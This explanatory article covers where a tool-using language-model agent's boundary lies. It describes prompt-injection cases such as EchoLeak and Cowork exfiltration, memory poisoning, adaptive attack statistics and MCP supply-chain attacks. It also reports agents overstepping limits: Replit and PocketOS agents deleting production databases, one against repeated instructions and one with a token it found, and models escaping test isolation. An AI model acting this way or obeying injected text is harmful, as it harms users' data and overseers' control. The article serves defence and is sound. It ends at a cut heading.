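# Where the boundary of a tool-using language model agent lies

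## The parts of an agent and three meanings of its boundary

A language model agent is a computer system in which a language model runs in a loop. The model receives text, writes a request for an action such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until it produces an answer. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents, as are office assistants that sort mail and file expenses. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the requested actions, and applies any checks its developers added.

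It is not obvious where such a system ends. A list of an office assistant's software would leave out the strangers whose messages can change what the assistant does, and the accounts department, which a message from the assistant can cause to pay a bill. The question matters in practice. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the boundary OpenAI had set to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to third parties.

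### One pass through the loop

An invented office assistant can search an employee's mailbox, open files on the company's shared drive, fetch web pages, and send mail from the employee's address. It can also start a subagent, another agent that takes over part of the task, to do research. The employee asks the assistant to deal with a supplier's invoice.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what the context contains in Codex: a system message, descriptions of the available tools, standing instructions, a note on permissions, a description of the local environment, and finally the user's request. The model reads this and either writes a message to the user, which ends the loop for now, or produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to carry out. Here the tool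 call is a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name. The model has no direct contact with the mailbox, so the harness runs the search with the employee's credentials, appends the message it finds to the context, and sends the whole text back to the model.

In later passes, the model likewise requests the attached invoice, then the purchase order on the shared drive. The amounts match but the bank account is new, so the model has the subagent look at the supplier's website, and finally it asks the harness to mail the accounts department. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Codex resends the conversation with every request instead of relying on OpenAI's server to store it, so the agent's continuity depends on material that the harness holds. When that material grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

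By the third or fourth pass, the supplier has written more of the context than the employee has. Codex gives each item a role to indicate how much weight the model should give it, but the role is only guidance and nothing enforces it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from outside material within a prompt. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in the context and the model treats it as an instruction.

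The agent here acts on the employee's authority, which makes the employee its principal. The supplier is not a principal, even though its words appear in the same context as the employee's.

### Components, trust boundaries and reach

"The boundary of the agent" can mean the edge of a list of components (model, harness, memory, tools), which an engineer needs to say what she has built. It can also mean a trust boundary, where somebody has to check the data or requests that cross because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. Trust boundaries run inside an agent as well as around it. The office assistant has one between its mailbox tool and its context, because anyone can send email to the mailbox. Finally, the boundary can mean the limit of the agent's reach, which is everything it can read or change, directly or through other systems.

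These boundaries can differ, as they do in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox that Cowork ran in. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can use. Cowork's was a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a workspace folder the user chose, a settings folder, and nothing else on the disk. A filter allowed outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork cannot work without it.

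An outside party then reported a flaw. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key to someone else's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and sent files from the workspace to that account. The filter let the traffic through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" but the data was still exfiltrated.

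A complete list of Cowork's components would not have revealed this, because the attacker's account was not a component and nobody had broken into any of the components. The trust boundary was in the wrong place. The filter treated Anthropic's service as a single trusted party, although every Anthropic customer, including the attacker, has an account there. The reach was also wider than the sandbox suggested, because it included every account behind the approved address. Anthropic added a check that passes only requests bearing the session's own token, which restricts requests by account as well as by destination.

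The list can also change while the reach stays nearly the same. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's whole loop inside the virtual machine, but later moved it out because users had no working assistant when the machine failed to start. Code that Claude runs still executes inside, under the same file and network controls, and Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal. Anthropic also moved out locally installed tool servers. The effect of that change is harder to dismiss, because those programs now run on the user's own computer and administrators have to decide which of them to allow. Some of Codex's tools can likewise run outside its sandbox. Bolin writes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

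### The office assistant, part by part

In the list below, the vendor is the company that sells the assistant and the firm is the employer.

| Part | Who controls it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer who trained it | Which tool call comes next; nothing directly |
| Harness, with standing instructions and approval rules | The vendor; the firm's administrators choose the settings | What enters the context and which tool calls run |
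| Context | The harness assembles it; vendor, employee, supplier and web authors all write parts of it | Every later output of the model |
| Memory | The harness stores it; earlier tasks supply the contents | Tasks that start weeks later |
| Mailbox search | The mail provider runs it; anyone with the address can add to it | Brings private mail and strangers' text into the context |
| File access | The firm; colleagues write the files | Brings in contracts and orders; alters them if the firm permits writing |
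| Web fetching | The owner of each page | Brings in strangers' text; the request itself can carry data out |
| Sending mail | The mail provider; the employee's credentials authorise it | What people and systems receive in the employee's name |
| Research subagent | The main agent writes its brief; the harness starts it and sets its tools | Its own tool calls, and the report it returns to the context |

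All this happens on the employee's authority, but the employee controls little beyond the wording of the request and perhaps a few approvals. The supplier has no authority but can still get text to the model through mail, attachments and its website.

The list contains no payment tool. But if the firm's accounting software accepts approvals by email from this employee's address, the assistant can cause a payment. The accounting software is then within the assistant's reach but is not one of its components.

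*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other national cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical similar to this one. A firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a tool in the agent's workflow. The tool is low-risk when judged on its own, but controlling it gives the attacker the agent's authority, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments while the logs look legitimate.

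It is unsettled whose authority an agent should carry. Cowork's virtual machine gets its own token, which is narrower than the user's credentials and which Anthropic can revoke separately. More broadly, an agent could be a principal in its own right or inherit the user's permissions, and Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

### How published accounts draw the line

Published accounts of agents agree that the model is inside the boundary, along with at least some of the software around it. They differ on whether to include tools, the environment and, less expectedly, the user.

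Google's map starts with an application that collects the user's commands and other data, and a perception step that prepares them. A reasoning core of one or more models follows. Around the core is what Google calls orchestration, which consists of memory, tools, retrieved documents, and sometimes auxiliary models such as safety classifiers. The last part is response rendering, which displays the answer. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes the tools and memory as "external components" but still puts them on the map, which makes sense for a map of risks because attackers target them. Rendering is an unusual entry, included because displaying an answer can move data. For example, a browser that loads an image from a link in the answer may send information to whoever runs the server. The office assistant could leak data this way, and a list of its tools would not show that risk.

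Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools, and an environment that includes the files, websites and systems the agent can access. This counts much of the agent's reach among its parts, which fits a little awkwardly with Anthropic's statement that "the same agent" has different data access on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. If the environment is a component, those are two different agents. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates parts from reach more clearly. Its layers are the model, the system's guardrails, the harness and the tools, and it treats reach as the result of sandboxing, file scope and network rules. It says that the same prompt injection may do little to a tightly confined agent and a lot to one with broad file access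 and stored credentials.

Gertler and colleagues define the harness as the layer between the model and the world, which excludes both the model's weights and the environment, such as the codebase that a coding agent edits. They include the sandbox and the permission rules as two separate items among eight because the two fail separately. A well-isolated program can still delete the wrong files in its own workspace, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox. They have evidence that the harness affects performance. On one set of 50 programming tasks, the same Claude model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also concede that their boundary "is not always sharp", because developers train models with particular harnesses in mind.

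In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw the line in yet another place. They want to explain accidents, so they define the system as whatever stays the same from one use to the next: training, the system prompt and the scaffolding code (their term for much of the harness). They count tools and retrieved information as part of the context of use. When a cause could belong to either category, they advise choosing the one that best points to a remedy. Letting the purpose decide seems right for component lists generally, since an accident investigator and a buyer comparing products can list different components for the same assistant without either being mistaken.

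There is less freedom in where to draw a trust boundary, because a misplaced one lets an attack through. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what an agent's security depends on, and spends little time on what belongs to the agent. Security engineers call the parts that security depends on the trusted computing base, and they want it to be small, predictable and beyond an attacker's influence. In an agent, the model is a central part of that base. Its behaviour is probabilistic, so even if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

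They also argue that an agent's security boundary is "fuzzy". A phone's operating system can enforce a permission when an app requests the address book. An agent turns a plain-language request almost directly into tool calls, often with no good place in between to enforce a rule. The firm wants the office assistant to "approve only genuine invoices", but the mail tool can't check whether an invoice is genuine. The mail tool can easily enforce "send nothing outside the firm", but that rule stops the assistant from answering the supplier.

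Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on real products and find a failure of secure information flow in each. In one attack, a coding agent could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking, so it could change part of its own harness.

The sources also disagree about whether an agent should trust its user. Díaz and colleagues want an agent to distinguish its controlling user's commands, which it may trust, from everything else it reads. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, treats user instructions as untrusted by default, like web pages and tool results. An exercise Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026 supports the stricter view. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prepared prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send stored cloud credentials to an outside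 address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attack came in the user's own message, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. According to Anthropic, the only defence that works in such a case is to limit which files the agent can open and where it can send data.

Engineers can limit an agent in four main ways. They can isolate the program (sandboxing), give it tokens that each permit particular operations on one object (capability scoping), give it no more authority than its task needs (least privilege), or track where data came from before it influences an action (information-flow control). Judging any of these limits for a given agent requires knowing which parts of the system can change what the agent does, and whether the limit still holds after the model makes a bad decision.

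## Retrieved text and memory that steer the agent

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it uses to read and write text. Role labels like those in Codex are also tokens in that sequence. In conventional software, a programmer can mark a customer's name as a value, and the database will then never run it as a command, whatever the customer typed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, points out that developers cannot check natural language this way because it has no fixed structure. Whether a sentence in a retrieved document acts as information or as an instruction therefore depends on how the model responds to it.

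An agent needs to follow some of the instructions it retrieves, so developers can't simply train the model to ignore them all. For example, an agent can't learn to use a tool unless the tool's documentation changes what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue in a software project, finds that the issue depends on another one, and decides to summarise both, which would probably please the user. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the agent to a program that loads more code while it runs. Web browsers do this with almost every page, and limit the danger by tracking which site a script came from and restricting what it can touch. An agent has no comparable record of where a sentence came from, and often little besides the model's training limits what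 the sentence can make it do.

Early research on prompt injection concerned users who typed instructions meant to override the developer's. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker leaves text where the model will later read it, without ever talking to the model. The researchers used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its own rules.

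### A hostile email in the invoice task

Suppose a stranger sends the employee a message that mentions the supplier, and she never opens it. When she asks the office assistant to deal with the supplier's invoice, the mailbox search returns both the stranger's message and the supplier's, and the harness appends them to the context. In the message, the stranger asks for some contracts from the shared drive, as if this were a normal part of handling the invoice. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it writes a tool call to open the contracts. The harness runs the call with the employee's credentials because it is well-formed and she is allowed to read the folder. A later tool call, such as an email or a web request, can then send the contents out.

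No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The call that opened the contracts looks much like the earlier call that opened the purchase order, so a check applied to each tool call separately would probably allow both.

The employee may not notice either, if the assistant's final answer mentions only the invoice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

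### Memory and later sessions

Hostile text can outlast a task if it enters the assistant's memory, which is called memory poisoning. Suppose that during the invoice task, the stranger's email says this supplier's invoices should always be copied to a certain address, and the model saves that instruction as a note. Next month the instruction reappears as the assistant's own memory, perhaps without any trace of the sender, even if the email has been deleted. Something similar could happen within one long task if the harness summarizes the conversation and the summary keeps an instruction but drops its source.

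There is less public evidence about memory than about single tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their eleven cases, but most of the large tests stop too early to catch such effects. Dziemian and colleagues gave the agent one turn to respond to the hostile text. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, score only the model's first response after it reads the hostile text. Both limits are sensible for a large test, but we can infer little from the resulting rates about a stored note that takes effect weeks later.

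Separate sessions can also hide the purpose of an attack. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier work on a sequence of routine file operations: listing files, encrypting them, and deleting the originals. An agent might do each one in a different session for an innocent reason, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mail and the files she can open, so the attack could expose any of these. The attacker needed no account at the company. If Copilot retrieved the email when the employee later asked a question, hidden instructions in it could make the model put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically,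 without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carried the details to the attacker.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own. The data leaked when Copilot displayed an answer. Google included rendering in its map of an agent because of this risk.

Microsoft had three defences against this attack. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions but missed the ones used here. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every form of link. The display accepted images only from approved addresses, but the attack used an approved Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. Anthropic's filter for Cowork had a similar weakness.

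Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of a production AI system, but the known extraction was the researchers' own demonstration. They write that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's reach in certain contexts. When those messages are excluded, Copilot can't help with tasks that depend on them, such as handling a supplier's emailed invoice.

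### Defences in the model and attackers who adapt

Developers also try to make the model itself resist. The main method is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which has separate levels for the system message, the developer, the user and tool results. The harness labels each input, and training teaches the model to follow the higher level when two conflict. The model should then follow the employee's request over a conflicting one in the stranger's email. A second method is a detector, usually a smaller model, that reads the incoming text and blocks whatever looks hostile.

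Both methods did well in early tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that these tests were too easy, because researchers had mostly replayed a fixed list of known attacks or run generic automated ones with little computing power. A real attacker can study a defence first. They attacked twelve published defences, most of them against prompt injection, by repeatedly proposing a text, testing it against the defended model and keeping what helped. Depending on the defence, they used gradients (calculations from inside the model), reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model suggested variations. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

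Most of the defences failed against the adaptive search. Two of them change only the prompt, either by marking off trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. On a standard benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with the adaptive search. The search also beat three of the four detectors in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office procedure, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. On a subset of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

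The attackers had generous conditions, with plenty of computing power and access to a detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take, and they grant that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks. They also suggest that a better kind of training might help. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks had failed, but training against attacks that kept adapting to the model had produced real robustness.

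OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red could alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, test drafts on a defender, and revise them. Training rewarded GPT-Red for valid attacks that worked, and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. The run used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

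After a correction for one grading error, GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that human participants had written for the 2025 competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On the strongest attacks and the task types that OpenAI had held out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The 4% figure may understate the model's vulnerability, since GPT-Red had also supplied its training material and a different attacker might find other weaknesses. But OpenAI ran that exercise without the protections it builds into its products, which would tend to make the attacks succeed more often.

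TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update of its system card, a developer's report of a model's test results. Indirect attacks succeeded against the three versions of GPT-5.6 at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77%. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded against one of them about 0.05% of the time.

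### What a low rate leaves open

Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with several large developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3.2%, succeeded. Success rates varied widely by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve in one try.

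Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They also kept finding successful attacks at a fairly steady pace against every model.

If each attack attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Under the formula, the 200-attempt rate would have been nearly 100%, so some tasks must have been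 much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards lowered the observed rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Attackers can also improve as they go. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a swarm of 16 attacking agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios, and the agents shared notes on what had nearly worked. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the test, the swarm succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 tries and in another 21 within the remaining 170.

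Training can't guarantee that a model will resist instructions in retrieved text, however low the measured rate of successful attacks, because a guarantee would have to cover every possible text, including those nobody has tried yet. A harness rule that stops the mail tool from sending outside the firm comes much closer to a guarantee, because no wording in an email changes how the rule works. The harness could still contain a bug, but an attacker can't find one by rephrasing a request to the model.

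### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is a fair amount of evidence that these weaknesses are temporary and that models will soon be good enough at telling whose instructions to follow. Among the Claude models in the competition, the stronger ones were more resistant. When Gray Swan replayed a collection of successful attacks, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Small, older models are far more vulnerable. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test of instructions planted in technical documents, the average success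 rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 and above 83% against three small models with downloadable weights.

A very capable model can still be easy to hijack. Across all the models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between scores on a hard science test and resistance to injection. They think a developer's training recipe matters more. The results from the swarm are consistent with this. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet each withstood the full attack in only 1 scenario out of 100.

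A newer model can do worse than an older one on some measures. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injection, and objects that a reassuring headline obscured this.

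The greater difficulty is that better models are also better attackers. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 76% of scenarios, but this fell to 34% when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon itself withstood every attack from the three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested it only against those models would have reported a perfect score.

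Their test may make the problem look worse than it is in a product. The attacker's goal was a random and usually harmless tool call, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model that obeys such a request might still refuse to send out someone's contracts. Google's protections outside the model were also switched off. In a smaller trial with those protections on, a related attack on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. There is still little public evidence about complete products, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new Gray Swan contest that targets the harnesses companies deploy.

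Developers seem to expect indirect prompt injection to remain a problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google's security team that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Kurakin and colleagues recommend defences outside the model as well, such as designs that keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, and so do Dziemian and colleagues. A firm that deploys the office assistant should therefore assume that a hostile message will eventually succeed, and decide beforehand what the assistant will be able to do when that happens.

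## Tools, credentials and the systems behind them

A tool's name doesn't reliably show what a hijacked assistant could do with it. A tool called "search mailbox" might use a credential that opens only one folder, or one that can read, send and delete everything in the account. What the tool can do depends on that credential and on what the system behind the tool allows anyone using the credential to do. For example, a tool that installs software can reach whatever the package registry behind it can reach. This mattered in OpenAI's July 2026 tests.

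### One tool call, from text to effect

In the last step of the invoice task, the model outputs a request for the harness to email the accounts department. Suppose another company runs the mail tool on its own server, and the systems involved use OAuth, the usual way for a person to give a program access to an account without sharing a password. Weeks earlier, the employee logged in and approved a list of permissions, called scopes. An authorisation server then issued the harness an access token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to its requests so that the employee doesn't have to log in again.

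| Step | Who checks whom |
|---|---|
| The model writes the tool call | The harness checks the call's form and its own approval rules; the model presents no credential |
| The harness sends the request to the tool server | The harness checks that it has reached the right server; the server checks the harness's token |
| The tool server asks the mail provider to send the message | The mail provider checks a second token, which it issued to the tool server |
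| The message reaches the accounting software | The software checks that the sender's address belongs to someone who may approve payments |

A message the employee never wanted can pass all of these checks. The tool call looks the same whether her request or a stranger's email led to it, and each later system checks little more than the credential or address it receives.

### The confused deputy

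This kind of failure is much older than language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler wrote over the records.

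The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for him. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from both the company and the user, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. He does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen to an agent when a firm connects a new tool, even if nothing else in the system changes.

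Tymshare first added a way for a program to declare which authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that name an object and grant particular operations on it. A user with no right to change the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability to do so.

In the invoice task, the office assistant is the deputy. The stranger can't open the contracts on the shared drive, but the employee can, and the harness opens them with her credentials. The assistant is a harder case than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the user and which from the company, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. A model has no reliable record of whose wishes a tool call serves. Even if the harness could attach a different authority to each call, it would often lack the information to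 choose the right one.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one tool server work with many agents. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. This doesn't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

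A tool server sends the harness a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The harness puts the list in the context, and later adds whatever the server returns when the model calls one of the tools. A server can also supply general instructions for the model on how to use it. Connecting a server expands what the agent can do, but it also lets the server's operator add text to the context, even before the model calls a tool.

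That text can change after the firm has approved the server. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time without the user doing anything. A server on the user's own computer changes only when the user installs an update, but few people inspect updates.

Servers can label their tools as, for example, read-only or destructive, and a harness might use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) stress that the labels are hints. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. A harness should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive by default, though the maintainers say that harnesses vary in how strictly they do this.

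Even an accurate label describes only one tool. The maintainers borrow the term "lethal trifecta" from the programmer Simon Willison for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. People routinely connect several servers at once, so the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Two of the office assistant's tools, mailbox search and sending mail, are enough to give it all three.

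### Authorisation in the current specification

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 makes authorisation optional. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), a server that the harness reaches over the web should follow a set of OAuth rules if it supports authorisation. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the harness should not follow these rules, and should take its credentials from its environment, the settings available to it on that machine. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the program that starts them, and recommends putting them in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a local server that only needs to check a calendar may be able to read most of the user's files.

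The rules for remote servers are stricter. The harness must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the harness's token on to the system behind it, so the mail tool in the example needs its own token from the mail provider. If these rules are followed, a malicious web-search server can't open the shared drive with the token it receives from the office assistant. This protection partly depends on whether the authorisation server supports tokens restricted to one service.

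The specification is looser about how much a token should permit. A harness should request only the scopes it needs, but it often can't tell what a new server's tools will require. If the server doesn't specify, the harness requests every scope the server lists, and the employee has to decide on a consent screen whether to approve them. When a later task needs more, the harness should request the new scopes together with the old ones to keep the access it already has. A token's permissions will therefore tend to grow as the employee uses the assistant.

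A shared credential creates another confused deputy. Schneider notes that MCP does not by itself identify which user a request comes from. A server can get this from the token if each user has their own. But if a firm's file server accesses the shared drive with a single administrator's credential for all staff, a junior employee's assistant could open the directors' papers, because the drive would treat every request as the administrator's.

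### An altered mail tool

These rules don't protect users who choose to trust a dishonest server. In September 2025, the security company Koi found such a server, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. It was named after Postmark, a company that delivers email for other firms' software. According to Postmark, an impostor published the package and built trust over its first fifteen versions. The next version sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server, which Koi traced to one added line of code.

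The package could do this because it had the users' own credentials for sending mail, which it needed for its job. No hostile text had to reach the model. The model called the tool to send an email and received an accurate report that it had been sent. A filter on the model's tool calls would not have caught the extra recipient, because the package added it after the call.

It is less clear how much mail the package took. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, but The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of only 1,643 downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but that did not remove copies already installed. Similar cases have followed. The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) describes imitation tool servers that stole credentials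 in an attack that researchers observed over four months.

### Two deleted databases

Agents have also done serious damage without an attacker involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its customers. The agent deleted his production database, which held live business data. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands in response to empty query results. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters.

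Replit had given the agent database access for development work, and the same access covered the live data, so the agent didn't need to find or steal a credential. SaaStr writes that "we never thought" the preview and development databases would be the same. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development from production databases automatically. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app.

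The agent that deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 used a credential that nobody had given it. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a Railway token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production volume, which took nine seconds.

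Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens that were all "effectively root", meaning each had full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists cover one workspace, one project or one environment, and a token for the test environment alone would probably have protected the live data. But Abdelwahab describes no simple token limited to managing domains. Only Railway's OAuth option, which is for outside apps, has permissions that narrow.

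Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program deleted one through the programming interface, the deletion took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through that interface were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to these deletions. Crane wrote his account while still working from a three-month-old backup, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data.

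Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the fact is also generated text and may not describe what led to the tool call. The rule the agent quoted was also about git, a program for tracking changes to code, and did not mention databases. Crane's broader point still holds. The safety rules he had put in the project's configuration had no effect on what Railway would accept from anyone holding the token.

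The agent could run commands and read files, so it could reach every account for which someone had left a working credential on the machine. It could therefore use Railway's deletion command, even though a list of its tools would not have included it. Railway now recommends its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent with a command line could still find and use an older token in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

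### METR's catalogue

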